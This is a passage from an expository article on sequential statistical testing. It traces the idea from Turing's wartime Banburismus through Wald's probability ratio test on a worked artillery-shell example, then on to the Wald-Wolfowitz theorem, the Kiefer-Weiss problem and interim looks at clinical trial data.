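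The naval operators chose three of eight wheels and put them in the machine in a particular order, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. That was too many for Bletchley's search machines, the bombes, which the codebreakers had built for army and air force ciphers with only 60 wheel orders. Turing devised a statistical procedure for identifying the right-hand wheel, which left only 42 orders to try. The codebreakers called the procedure Banburismus because a printer in the town of Banbury supplied the sheets on which they recorded the evidence.

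For each piece of evidence $E$, the codebreakers compared its probability if a guess $H$ was right with its probability if the guess was wrong. Turing called the result a factor in favour of the guess. When both hypotheses are fully specified, it is the likelihood ratio. Factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so he took logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition, and he named the unit a deciban:

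$$\text{score in decibans} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}$$

Evidence scores about 3 decibans if it is twice as probable when the guess is right as when it is wrong, and 10 if it is ten times as probable. Evidence against the guess has a negative score. Good thought that the smallest change people could perceive intuitively was about one deciban, or perhaps half of one.

Wald's test follows the same ratio, but Turing used it in a Bayesian method, which started from the odds on a guess before any evidence came in. A guess that starts at 100 to 1 against needs 20 decibans to reach even odds and 40 to become a 100 to 1 favourite. Codebreakers could often find sensible starting odds, for instance by counting the possible settings, but a navy comparing two new projectiles may have nothing similar to count. Wald's limits control alpha and beta without starting odds, so the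 buyer and the manufacturer do not have to agree on how promising a design looked before testing.

Turing also calculated in advance how much evidence Banburismus would produce on average, and how much the total would vary. If the scores follow a normal curve, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their mean. If the correct guess scores 16 decibans on average, the standard deviation is about 12, and the correct guess ends with a negative score about 9% of the time. Good recalled that the variation in Banburismus was disconcertingly large.

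Turing noticed, too, that the factor against a true hypothesis always has an average of exactly 1. Take a lot of shells with 5% duds and a rival hypothesis of 15%. Each dud multiplies the ratio in favour of the rival by 0.15/0.05, and each sound shell multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, so the average factor is

$$0.05\times\frac{0.15}{0.05}+0.95\times\frac{0.85}{0.95}=0.15+0.85=1$$

Good regarded this as equivalent to the fundamental identity of sequential analysis, which Wald published in his 1944 article on cumulative sums. He added that Wald found useful applications for it that Turing had not anticipated.

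Turing therefore has the earliest claim to a working sequential test of this kind, and Wald to the general theory, which he wrote up in a form that other people could read and apply. Good said that Turing never published his statistical ideas because after the war he was too busy with computers and artificial intelligence. Naval codebreakers gave up Banburismus in September 1943 because new, more powerful bombes had made the shortcut unnecessary. The SRG submitted Wald's report that same month.

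Good kept the secret until 1976. His 1950 book discussed sequential analysis, which Zabell points out was safe because Wald and Barnard had already published on it. Good explained the deciban by analogy with the decibel and did not mention Banbury. But he did remark that the technique was "clearly not restricted to the quality control of goods".

Zabell concludes that Turing developed his test independently of both Wald and Barnard. Barnard's independence from Turing is less certain, because Good once discussed the method with Barnard in 1941 or 1942, though without mentioning codes. Good still remembered the conversation vividly decades later because he had worried at the time about a breach of security.

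## How does the sequential probability ratio test work?

To run an SPRT, an inspector needs to know how each result changes the likelihood ratio and where to set the two limits.

### The running ratio

The SPRT compares two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible result. In the shell example, the null hypothesis is that 5% of the shells are duds, and the alternative is that 15% are. "The lot is good" is too vague to be a simple hypothesis because it doesn't specify a dud rate.

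Suppose the shells fail independently of each other. If a fraction $p$ of them are duds, then a particular sequence of $n$ shells with $d$ duds has probability $p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$. Dividing this probability at 15% by the same probability at 5% gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{n-d}\approx 3^{d}\times 0.895^{\,n-d}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each dud triples it, and each sound shell lowers it by about a tenth, so it takes roughly ten sound shells to cancel one dud. A sound shell is weak evidence that a lot is good because most shells in a bad lot are sound too.

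After each shell, the inspector compares the ratio with an upper limit $A$ and a lower limit $B$:

- if $\Lambda_n \ge A$, stop and reject the lot;
- if $\Lambda_n \le B$, stop and accept the lot;
- otherwise, fire another shell.

### Deriving the limits

Call the true error probabilities of the test $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$, to distinguish them from the values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the inspector wants.

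Take all the sequences of results that end in rejection. When the inspector stops, the ratio is at least $A$, so each of these sequences is at least $A$ times as probable in a bad lot as in a good one. The same must hold for their sum. In a good lot the sequences add up to $\alpha'$, the probability of false rejection. In a bad lot they add up to $1-\beta'$, because the test rejects every bad lot that it does not accept. Therefore

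$$1-\beta' \ge A\,\alpha'$$

The sequences that end in acceptance are at most $B$ times as probable in a bad lot as in a good one. They add up to $\beta'$ in a bad lot and $1-\alpha'$ in a good one, so

$$\beta' \le B\,(1-\alpha')$$

If the ratio always landed exactly on a limit, both lines would be equations. Wald treated them as equations, put in the error probabilities he wanted and solved for the limits:

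$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For the shells, $A = 0.90/0.05 = 18$ and $B = 0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$. The inspector rejects the lot once the results are 18 times as probable at 15% duds as at 5%, and accepts it once they are about 9.5 times as probable at 5% as at 15%.

TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, a teaching page for engineers, stresses that the limits depend only on the two error probabilities. An inspector who wanted to distinguish 1% duds from 3% with the same error probabilities would use the same limits, 18 and 0.105. The dud rates affect only how far each result moves the ratio. Designing the 77-shell plan, by contrast, meant searching through sample sizes and acceptance numbers for a pair that kept both error probabilities low enough.

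### Overshoot

The ratio rarely equals a limit exactly. After three straight duds it is 27, well above the limit of 18. This excess, called overshoot, makes the true error probabilities differ from the nominal ones.

The two inequalities show how large the difference can be. With Wald's limits they become

$$\alpha'(1-\beta)\le\alpha(1-\beta'),\qquad \beta'(1-\alpha)\le\beta(1-\alpha')$$

Since $1-\beta'$ and $1-\alpha'$ cannot exceed 1, it follows that $\alpha' \le \alpha/(1-\beta)$ and $\beta' \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$. Adding the two lines and cancelling the products that appear on both sides gives

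$$\alpha'+\beta'\le\alpha+\beta$$

For the shells, the probability of false rejection is therefore at most 5.6%, the probability of false acceptance is at most 10.5%, and their sum is at most 15%. One of the two probabilities may slightly exceed its nominal value, but not both.

These are worst cases. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways the shell test can end gives a false rejection rate of about 3.5% and a false acceptance rate of about 9.6%. The false rejection rate is further below its nominal value because a rejection always comes on a dud, which triples the ratio and can carry it far past 18. Among good lots that the test wrongly rejects, the final ratio averages about 26. An acceptance always comes on a sound shell, which can carry the ratio past the acceptance threshold by a tenth at most.

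Overshoot grows when a single observation carries a lot of evidence. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with the same nominal error rates, 0.05 and 0.10, on two distributions so different that the average test needed only 1.59 observations. The true error rates were 0.012 and 0.022. Such a test is much stricter than the user asked for, so it uses more observations than the requested error rates require.

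Wald thought this was the only real drawback. In a passage from his 1947 textbook that QuantEcon reprints, he argued that his approximate limits "cannot result in any appreciable increase" in either error, though they might lengthen the test appreciably. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) object that the approximate limits do not guarantee either error rate separately. They add that many trials require a firm bound on at least the false rejection rate, and that software packages use these limits anyway.

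Setting the limits at $A = 1/\alpha$ and $B = \beta$ guarantees that neither error exceeds its nominal value, because the first inequality implies $\alpha' \le 1/A$ and the second implies $\beta' \le B$. For the shells, this changes the limits slightly, from 18 and 0.105 to 20 and 0.10. The shell test does not need the stricter limits, since its true errors are already below 5% and 10%, but they are safer when the true errors cannot be calculated.

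Fischer and Ramdas also propose recovering some of the wasted observations by capping the ratio at the rejection limit, since evidence beyond that point cannot change the verdict. Capping lowers the ratio's average under the null hypothesis, so the test can multiply each new factor by a number slightly above 1 without breaking the guarantee on false rejection. The ratio then reaches the limit sooner. In simulations with normally distributed data and tests that stopped only to reject, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations.

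### The inspector's chart

Nobody needs to multiply ratios on a firing range. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the condition for continuing becomes

$$\ln B < d\ln 3-(n-d)\ln\frac{0.95}{0.85} < \ln A$$

Solving for $d$ gives two straight lines. The inspector accepts the lot when the number of duds is on or below the first and rejects it when the number is on or above the second:

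$$d_{\text{accept}}=gn-h_A,\qquad d_{\text{reject}}=gn+h_R$$

For any good rate $p_0$ and bad rate $p_1$, the slope and the intercepts share a denominator, $k$:

$$k=\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)},\quad g=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1},\quad h_A=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta},\quad h_R=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

In the shell example, the lines start at −1.86 and +2.39, and both have a slope of about 0.092. Because they are parallel, the gap between them stays at about 4.25 duds. The slope is equivalent to a dud rate of about 9.2%, which lies between the good rate and the bad one. The count tends to rise more slowly than the lines and reach the lower one if the lot's dud rate is below 9.2%, and to rise faster and reach the upper one if the rate is above it.

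*Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), explains how to use such charts. The chart is divided into zones for acceptance, rejection and indecision, and the inspector plots the running count of duds, moving one step to the right with each item. Inspectors can use a table instead. Since duds come in whole numbers, they round the value on the acceptance line down and the value on the rejection line up. ISO recalculated the slopes and intercepts instead of using approximate limits, so that its plans meet the stated risks.

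With Wald's limits, the table for the shells begins:

| Duds so far | Accept at shell | Reject if the last dud came by shell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | – |
| 1 | 32 | – |
| 2 | 42 | – |
| 3 | 53 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 17 |
| 5 | 75 | 28 |
| 6 | 86 | 39 |

The earliest possible acceptance is after 21 sound shells, and the earliest rejection is after three straight duds. About 34% of good lots and 3% of bad lots pass at shell 21. Rounding can change some entries. At shell 42 the acceptance line is at 2.0004, just high enough to accept a lot with two duds, but an inspector who rounded the slope to 0.0919 and the intercept to −1.861 would have to wait until shell 43.

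### A run of 27 shells

In this invented run, the inspector fires 27 shells and finds duds at shells 5, 12, 15, 26 and 27:

| Shells | Result | Duds so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | sound | 0 | 0.64 |
| 5 | dud | 1 | 1.92 |
| 6–11 | sound | 1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | dud | 2 | 2.96 |
| 13–14 | sound | 2 | 2.37 |
| 15 | dud | 3 | 7.11 |
| 16–25 | sound | 3 | 2.34 |
| 26 | dud | 4 | 7.01 |
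| 27 | dud | 5 | 21.03 |

After 11 shells the ratio is almost back at 1. One dud in 11 is a rate of 9.1%, which is close to the slope of the lines, so it favours neither hypothesis.

The third dud, at shell 15, is evidence that the lot is bad, but the inspector continues because three duds lead to rejection only if they come within the first six shells. A fourth dud at shell 16 or 17 would have ended the test. Instead, the next ten shells are sound, and the ratio falls to 2.34, roughly where it was before the third dud.

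Two duds in a row then raise the ratio above 18, so the inspector rejects the lot after 27 shells. Under the 77-shell plan, the inspector could not decide yet, because a lot with up to 7 duds still passes.

The order of the results matters. If the same 22 sound shells had come first, the lot would have passed at shell 21 and the inspector would never have seen the five duds. The error probabilities already account for this because they cover every possible order of results, though the outcome of a particular case can look unfair to either side.

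### How long can a test last?

The probability that the test continues forever is zero. While the test is undecided, the ratio is below 18, so another 47 sound shells in a row would be enough to bring it below 0.105 and end the test. In a lot with 5% duds, the next 47 shells are all sound about 9% of the time. So whatever has happened before, the chance of getting through another 47 shells without a verdict is at most 91%. The chance of getting through $m$ such stretches is at most $0.91^m$, which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The same reasoning works for any dud rate, with a suitable run of duds or sound shells. In practice the test ends much sooner than this argument suggests.

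But no number of shells is guaranteed to be enough. If exactly every eleventh shell in a lot were a dud, the inspector would have to keep firing until shell 934. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) warns that a classical sequential plan may use as many items as the whole lot contains. Long runs are most likely when the true defect rate is close to the slope of the lines, so the inspector uses the most shells on lots that are neither good nor bad under the specification.

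A testing officer with a fixed supply of shells therefore needs to set a maximum number of shots. Truncation means stopping at that maximum and giving a verdict even if the count is still between the lines. A common rule, which TU Berlin describes, is to choose whichever hypothesis the ratio then favours.

Suppose the maximum is 77 shells, the same as in the fixed-sample plan. About 9% of good lots and 10% of bad lots are still undecided at that point. The ratio is below 1 with 7 duds and above 1 with 8, so the inspector accepts an undecided lot with 7 or fewer and rejects one with 8 or more. Forcing the verdict raises both errors:

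| Maximum number of shells | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 130 | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| 77 | 4.6% | 12.6% |

With a maximum of 77 shells, the false acceptance rate is well above the permitted 10%. Many of the bad lots that pass at shell 77 with 6 or 7 duds would have failed if the inspector had kept firing. A maximum of 130 shells keeps both error rates within their limits, because by then fewer than 2% of either good or bad lots are still undecided.

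It is safer to calculate a truncated test's error rates with the maximum included than to rely on a rule of thumb. ISO sets a maximum for each of its plans and calculates their operating characteristic curves with that maximum in place. TU Berlin says that truncation usually has a negligible effect if the maximum is at least twice the average number of trials when the alternative is true. For the shells, the maximum of 77 is roughly twice that average, and the effect is not negligible.

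### What the inspector must assume

The error limits hold under three conditions.

The inspector must fully specify both hypotheses, naming 5% and 15% or some other pair of rates, before the test can assign a value to a dud. The guarantees also cover lots with fewer than 5% duds or more than 15%, because replacing a dud with a sound shell can only move the count closer to acceptance. A lot with 3% duds is therefore less likely to fail than one with 5%, and a lot with 20% is less likely to pass than one with 15%. The guarantees do not cover rates between 5% and 15%. Experimenters who cannot name an alternative, or who want to check results only after whole batches, need the later methods that grew out of Wald's.

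The results must also be independent, with the same probability of a dud at each shot. That is roughly true if the inspector draws shells at random from a lot so large that removing them hardly changes it, but not if the duds come in clusters. Suppose damp ruins whole crates of three shells, so that 5% of the crates contain only duds and the rest contain none. The overall dud rate is still 5%, so the lot is good. If the inspector opens crates and fires all three shells from each, the first crate leads to rejection 5% of the time. A bad second crate after a sound first one also leads to rejection, because it puts three duds within the first six shells. The chance of false rejection is then 9.75% after six shells, nearly twice the limit for the entire test. The error arises because the calculation treats three duds with one cause as three separate pieces of evidence. TU Berlin warns that with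 dependent data the true errors can be orders of magnitude above the target.

Finally, the inspector must fix the rule before seeing any results, including the hypotheses, the two limits, any maximum sample size and the verdict at that maximum. ISO likewise forbids switching from one type of sampling plan to another during the inspection of a lot. The inspector must also stop when the rule requires it. If the inspector fires a few more shells to be sure after the count reaches the acceptance line, a good lot that has already passed may be rejected.

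## How many trials does the test save, and is any test better?

The inspector in the worked example rejected the lot after 27 shells instead of 77, but another run could have lasted longer than 77. A fairer measure is the average sample number, which is the average number of shells tested before the inspector reaches a decision. It depends on the lot's true dud rate, and Wald found a way to estimate the average without listing every possible run.

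### Wald's identity

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures the evidence so far. In the shell example, each dud adds ln 3, or about 1.099, and each sound shell subtracts about 0.111. A lot with 5% duds therefore changes the total by an average of

$$0.05\times1.099-0.95\times0.111\approx-0.051$$

per shell. In a lot with 15% duds the average change is +0.070.

Let $z$ be the evidence from one shell, $N$ the number of shells the inspector fires, and $S_N$ the total evidence at the end. Wald's identity is

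$$E[S_N]=E[N]\times E[z]$$

This is obvious if $N$ is fixed in advance, but in a sequential test the results determine $N$. The identity still holds because the inspector decides whether to fire the tenth shell after seeing only the first nine. The tenth result is independent of that decision, so it contributes, on average, $E[z]$ times the probability that the test gets that far. Adding up these probabilities for all shells gives $E[N]$.

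The total evidence at the end is easy to estimate, because the test stops close to one of its two limits, ln 18 ≈ 2.89 or ln 0.105 ≈ −2.25. A good lot passes about 95% of the time, so its expected total is about 0.95 × (−2.25) + 0.05 × 2.89 ≈ −1.99. In general, as TU Berlin also derives,

$$E_0[N]\approx\frac{(1-\alpha)\ln B+\alpha\ln A}{E_0[z]},\qquad E_1[N]\approx\frac{\beta\ln B+(1-\beta)\ln A}{E_1[z]}$$

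where the subscript 0 stands for the null hypothesis and 1 for the alternative. For the shells, this gives about 39 for a good lot and 34 for a bad one. Bad lots take fewer shells even though the rejection limit is further from zero, because a shell from a bad lot carries more evidence on average.

The division fails when the true dud rate is about 9.2%, the slope of the lines on the inspector's chart, because the average evidence per shell and the expected total are then both zero. A similar identity for squares still works: the expected value of $S_N^2$ equals $E[N]$ times the variance of $z$. At this rate the test ends at the upper limit about 44% of the time, the expected square is 2.89 × 2.25 ≈ 6.5, and the variance is 0.122, so the average is about 53 shells. Wald's first bounds on the expected number were too far apart to be useful near such a rate, and he derived closer ones in *Some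 Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*.

### The saving on shells

These formulas ignore overshoot, which lengthens the test. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives the true averages. The last column shows the fairest comparison, the 77-shell plan with an inspector who stops once the verdict is certain.

| True dud rate | Wald's formula | True average | 77-shell plan, stopped when certain |
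|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 42 | 73 |
| 9.2% | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| 15% | 34 | 39 | 52 |

Compared with firing all 77 shells, the SPRT saves 46% on good lots and 49% on bad ones. The approximate averages should be compared with the approximate plan of 67 shells, and that comparison gives savings of 41% and 50%.

Compared with an inspector who stops once the result is certain, the SPRT saves 31 shells on a good lot but only 13 on a bad one, because that inspector already stops early on most bad lots. For a factory whose lots are mostly good, the SPRT's main advantage is that it can accept a lot early.

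The averages fall further when a lot is better or worse than specified. A lot with 2% duds needs about 27 shells, and one with 30% needs about 13. But when the dud rate is near 9%, the SPRT saves only 7 shells compared with stopping once the result is certain, and about a quarter of these lots are still undecided after 77 shells.

### Is half the usual saving?

The savings usually quoted from Wald, 47% to 63%, are for normally distributed measurements and a test with one error rate at 1% and the other at 5%. If alpha is the 1% rate, the test saves 63% when the null hypothesis is true and 47% when the alternative is. A strict alpha puts the rejection limit far away, so the test takes longer to reject a bad lot than to accept a good one.

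These percentages follow from formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026), which compares the SPRT with the best fixed-sample test in an idealised model. Evidence arrives continuously as Brownian motion, a random path with a steady drift, which is +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other. The path cannot jump past a limit, so there is no overshoot. Many tests behave almost like this model when each observation carries little evidence.

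If both error rates equal $\alpha$, the fixed-sample test needs an observation time of $z_\alpha^2$, where $z_\alpha$ is the point on the normal curve with probability $\alpha$ above it. The SPRT's average time is

$$\frac{1-2\alpha}{2}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At error rates of 5%, the two times are 2.71 and 1.32, a saving of 51%. The saving is 46% at 10%, 58% at 1% and 64% at 0.1%. Doerks and colleagues proved that the saving always increases as errors become rarer, from 36% towards 75%.

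For very small $\alpha$, the SPRT needs a time of about half of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and the fixed-sample test about twice $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the maximum saving is 75%. S. A. Aivazian derived this limit in 1959, and Robert Bechhofer also studied the test's limiting efficiency in *A Note on the Limiting Relative Efficiency of the Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1960). No practical test gets close to the limit, because saving 70% requires error rates of about 2 in 10 million, and saving 74% requires about $2\times10^{-40}$.

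With unequal error rates, no minimum saving is guaranteed under both hypotheses. If a buyer tolerates a false rejection rate of 5% but a false acceptance rate of only one in a million, the formulas give a saving of 85% on bad lots but only 37% on good ones, because the test needs much more evidence to accept a lot than to reject one. As the false acceptance rate shrinks further, the saving on good lots falls towards 5%. Doerks and colleagues point out that Aivazian was wrong to claim that the SPRT saves at least 43% whenever both error rates are below 3%.

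### The theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz

Wald conjectured that no test with the same error rates could need fewer trials on average than the SPRT. He and Wolfowitz, who had worked with Wallis on the air-combat study, proved this five years after the first report. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) compares an SPRT with any other test of the same two simple hypotheses. If the other test's false rejection and false acceptance rates are no larger than the SPRT's, then its expected number of observations is at least as large as the SPRT's, whichever hypothesis is true. The observations must be independent and all follow the same distribution.

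Surprisingly, the SPRT needs the fewest trials on average under both hypotheses at once. The theorem implies that a manufacturer who mostly delivers good lots cannot shorten the average test for those lots, even by lengthening it for bad ones, without increasing at least one error rate.

The theorem covers only tests whose error rates are no higher than the SPRT's true rates, which can differ from the rates its user asked for. In the shell example the true rates are 3.5% and 9.6%, so no test with errors that low can average fewer than 42 observations on good lots or 39 on bad ones. A test that used the full allowance of 5% and 10% might need fewer observations on both kinds of lot. The capped ratio proposed by Fischer and Ramdas saves observations by using error probability that overshoot would otherwise leave unused, so it does not contradict the theorem.

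### Paying for shells and for mistakes

In the proof, a decision-maker pays $c$ for each shell tested, $w_0$ for a false rejection and $w_1$ for a false acceptance. The decision-maker assigns a probability $\pi$ to the lot being bad before testing begins, and tries to minimise the expected total cost.

After each shell, the decision-maker updates the probability $\pi$ that the lot is bad. The expected loss is $\pi w_1$ from accepting the lot, $(1-\pi)w_0$ from rejecting it, and $c$ plus the expected loss from the best later decisions if testing continues. If the lot is almost certainly good, the expected loss from accepting it is less than the cost $c$ of another shell, so it is better to stop and accept. Likewise, it is better to stop and reject a lot that is almost certainly bad.

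The probabilities $\pi$ at which continuing is best form a single interval. To see why, note that the expected cost of any fixed plan for continuing is a straight line when plotted against $\pi$. The lowest expected cost of continuing at each $\pi$ is the minimum over these lines, so it forms a curve that never bends upwards. The expected cost of accepting is also a straight line, which starts below that curve at $\pi=0$ and can cross it only once. The same argument applies to rejecting, starting from $\pi=1$.

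The decision-maker therefore continues while the probability that the lot is bad stays between two limits. These limits never move, because future shells cost the same and carry the same kind of evidence however many have already gone. The probability depends on the results only through the likelihood ratio, since

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{results})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\Lambda_n$$

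Fixed limits on the probability are therefore fixed limits on the likelihood ratio, so the optimal procedure is an SPRT. With even starting odds, the shell test's limits of 0.105 and 18 correspond to probabilities of 9.5% and 94.7%.

The harder part of the proof runs in the other direction. For any SPRT whose limits lie on either side of 1, and for any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, one can find costs that make that SPRT the cheapest procedure. Suppose a rival test has error rates no larger than the SPRT's. The rival pays no more for mistakes, but its total cost cannot be lower, so it must pay at least as much for shells:

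$$(1-\pi)E_0[N]+\pi E_1[N]\le(1-\pi)E_0[N^*]+\pi E_1[N^*]$$

where $N^*$ is the number of shells in the rival test. This holds for every starting probability. Letting $\pi$ approach 0 gives $E_0[N]\le E_0[N^*]$, and letting it approach 1 gives $E_1[N]\le E_1[N^*]$.

The result does not depend on the starting probability or the costs used in the proof, so an inspector can rely on the theorem without believing in either. According to TU Berlin, this method of proof was unusual at the time because many statisticians considered reasoning from starting probabilities incompatible with controlling error rates. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick generalized the decision-maker's problem in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), allowing more than two possible actions. The original proof was demanding enough in its details that Skibinsky (1963) wrote notes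 on it, which included material that Wald and Wolfowitz had left out for one of the lemmas.

### Lots between good and bad

The theorem covers only the two dud rates in the hypotheses. If a real lot has a different rate, such as 9%, another test can need fewer shells on average than the SPRT.

The Brownian model shows how serious this can be. Suppose the true drift is zero, exactly midway between the two hypotheses. The path then has no tendency to reach either limit and wanders until chance takes it there. If both error rates equal $\alpha$, its average time is

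$$\frac14\left(\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

This is 80% of the fixed sample when the error rates are 5%, 98% when they are 1% and 125% when they are 0.1%. In this case, the SPRT needs more trials on average than the fixed-sample test once the error rates fall below about 0.8%. Lower error rates require limits that are further apart, and a path without drift takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance. The fixed sample grows much more slowly as the error rates fall.

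In *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test to Reduce the Sample Size* (1960), T. W. Anderson objected that the SPRT needs the most observations when the user hardly cares which decision it reaches. He studied normal measurements with a known variance, replaced the two constant limits with sloping lines, and set a maximum number of observations. His calculations for two cases showed a considerable reduction in the average number of observations when the true mean lies between the two hypothesized values. By the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, such a change cannot reduce the average under either hypothesis unless it raises an error rate.

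### The Kiefer-Weiss problem

In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed what is now called the Kiefer-Weiss problem. The problem is to find, among all tests that meet given limits on alpha and beta, the one whose largest average sample number is as small as possible. The largest is taken over every possible true rate, including those between the hypotheses.

Kiefer and Weiss noticed that the answer can come from an easier problem, which is to find the test with the smallest average number of trials at one chosen rate between the hypotheses. If that test's average is highest at the chosen rate, the test also solves the original problem. Any other test would need at least as many trials on average at that rate, so its largest average could not be smaller.

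Finding the test for a chosen in-between rate resembles the decision-maker's problem, except that the shells are counted as if the lot had that rate. The computer works backwards from a maximum number of shells. At the maximum, it picks the verdict with the smaller loss for each possible count of duds. One shell earlier, it compares the loss from each verdict with the loss from firing once more, and it repeats this comparison back to the start. It then adjusts the weights on the two errors until alpha and beta have the right values, and adjusts the chosen rate until the average number of shells peaks there.

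The limits of such a test move closer together as it continues, because a long undecided run suggests that the true rate is between the hypotheses. In that case, more shells are expensive and a wrong verdict matters little. *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) describes this as gradually reducing the confidence the test requires.

Weiss found in 1962 that even the simplest pass-or-fail case needed heavy computing. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, solved it numerically for several pairs of rates, including 5% against 15%, the same pair as in the shell example. They set alpha and beta equal and compared three tests at the true rate where the Kiefer-Weiss test has its largest average, which was between 7.7% and 8.9%:

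| Each error rate | Fixed sample | SPRT average | SPRT length that 1% of runs exceed | Kiefer-Weiss average | Kiefer-Weiss maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 40.5 | 149 | 38.6 | 128 |
| 5% | 93 | 71.9 | 269 | 64.8 | 182 |
| 1% | 181 | 173.1 | 660 | 134.3 | 302 |
| 0.5% | 224 | 228.8 | 884 | 167.1 | 345 |
| 0.1% | 322 | 388.0 | 1,502 | 246.2 | 465 |

At error rates of 10%, the Kiefer-Weiss test needs on average only two fewer shells than the SPRT. At error rates of 0.5%, the SPRT needs more shells than the fixed-sample test, while the Kiefer-Weiss test needs a quarter fewer.

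An SPRT can run much longer than its average. At these rates, one SPRT in a hundred with error probabilities of 1% takes more than 660 shells, over three and a half times the fixed sample. Novikov and colleagues call this catastrophic. A Kiefer-Weiss test can also need more shells than the fixed sample, but never more than a set maximum, here 302, so a testing officer knows how much ammunition to bring.

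Novikov and colleagues nevertheless warn against choosing a test by its largest average sample size. At the rate where that average occurs, the Kiefer-Weiss test accepts about half the lots, so its result is no more useful than a coin toss. They think performance under the two hypotheses matters more. Under those hypotheses, when alpha and beta are similar, the fixed-sample test needs 1.8 to 2.4 times as many observations as the Kiefer-Weiss test, so the Kiefer-Weiss test keeps most of the SPRT's saving.

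Their warning is fair if in-between lots are rare. But the army pays for every shell it fires, including those that lead to a useless verdict, and a factory whose dud rate drifts around 9% would produce many in-between lots. Limiting the length of the test is then worth firing a few extra shells from clearly good or bad lots. With the error rates of the original shell example, the SPRT averages only 62 shells at 9.2% duds, so a sensible maximum, such as the earlier 130 shells, largely solves the problem of long tests.

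### Simpler tests with a maximum

Inspectors in the 1960s could not run the exact calculation for every contract. James Higgins, a student at Cornell, compiled a catalogue of 442 pass-or-fail plans that came close to the Kiefer-Weiss optimum. He published the 52 he thought most useful in *Bernoulli Sampling Plans Which Approximately Minimize the Maximum Expected Sample Size* and compared them with the SPRT and fixed-size samples.

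In 1976 Gary Lorden proposed a simpler method, the 2-SPRT, which runs two one-sided tests at once. For the shells, one test compares a dud rate of 9% with 5%, and the other compares 9% with 15%. The inspector rejects the lot when the results are 20 times as probable at 9% as at 5%, and accepts it when they are 10 times as probable at 9% as at 15%. These limits cap the chance of a false rejection at 5% and of a false acceptance at 10%.

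Both tests measure evidence for a rate of 9%, so a run that stays near that rate moves towards both limits instead of remaining between them. This 2-SPRT always ends by shell 176. But it takes longer to decide clear cases, needing 34 sound shells in a row to accept a lot instead of 21, and six duds in a row to reject one instead of three.

Huffman (1980) found an explicit way to choose the in-between rate and the limits so that the 2-SPRT's largest average number of trials comes very close to the Kiefer-Weiss minimum. As the error rates shrink, the gap between the two grows more slowly than the square root of the minimum, so it becomes negligible as a share of the total.

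## What if the results are checked in batches or at any time?

An inspector on a firing range can update the chart after every shell, but the results of a medical trial arrive over years, often from many hospitals, and the committee that reviews them may meet only once or twice a year. Other experimenters want to check whenever they please, or cannot specify the alternative hypothesis that the SPRT needs. Statisticians developed group sequential tests for checking results in batches and anytime-valid methods for checking them at any moment.

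### The cost of unplanned looks

In the navy's comparison of two projectile designs over 1,000 firings, suppose the officers apply the ordinary 5% test to all the results so far after every 200 firings, and stop as soon as the difference is significant. If the designs are equally good, the chance of wrongly declaring one better is 5% at any single check but 14% over all five.

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published this calculation in 1969. The table combines figures from University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, and Lakens's online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*:

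| Equally spaced looks | Chance of false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Five separate experiments would produce at least one false winner 22.6% of the time. Five looks at one experiment produce one less often because each look includes the earlier results. This difference shrinks when the batches are unequal. If an experimenter looks after 10 observations and again after 10,000, the first 10 hardly affect the second result, and the chance of a false rejection is close to 9.75%, compared with 8.3% for two equal batches.

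An experimenter who can keep collecting data and checking the results is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even when it is true, because chance will carry the results past any fixed significance limit.

The remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. McPherson explained this to doctors in 1974 in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showing that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) write in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* that the idea spread slowly, partly because trials in the 1970s seldom had their data ready in time for an early analysis. It became routine after software matured and American and European regulators endorsed such designs in guidance first published in 1998.

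### Limits for five looks

A group sequential test sets a limit at each look for the z-score, the number of standard deviations between the result and what the null hypothesis predicts. An ordinary 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

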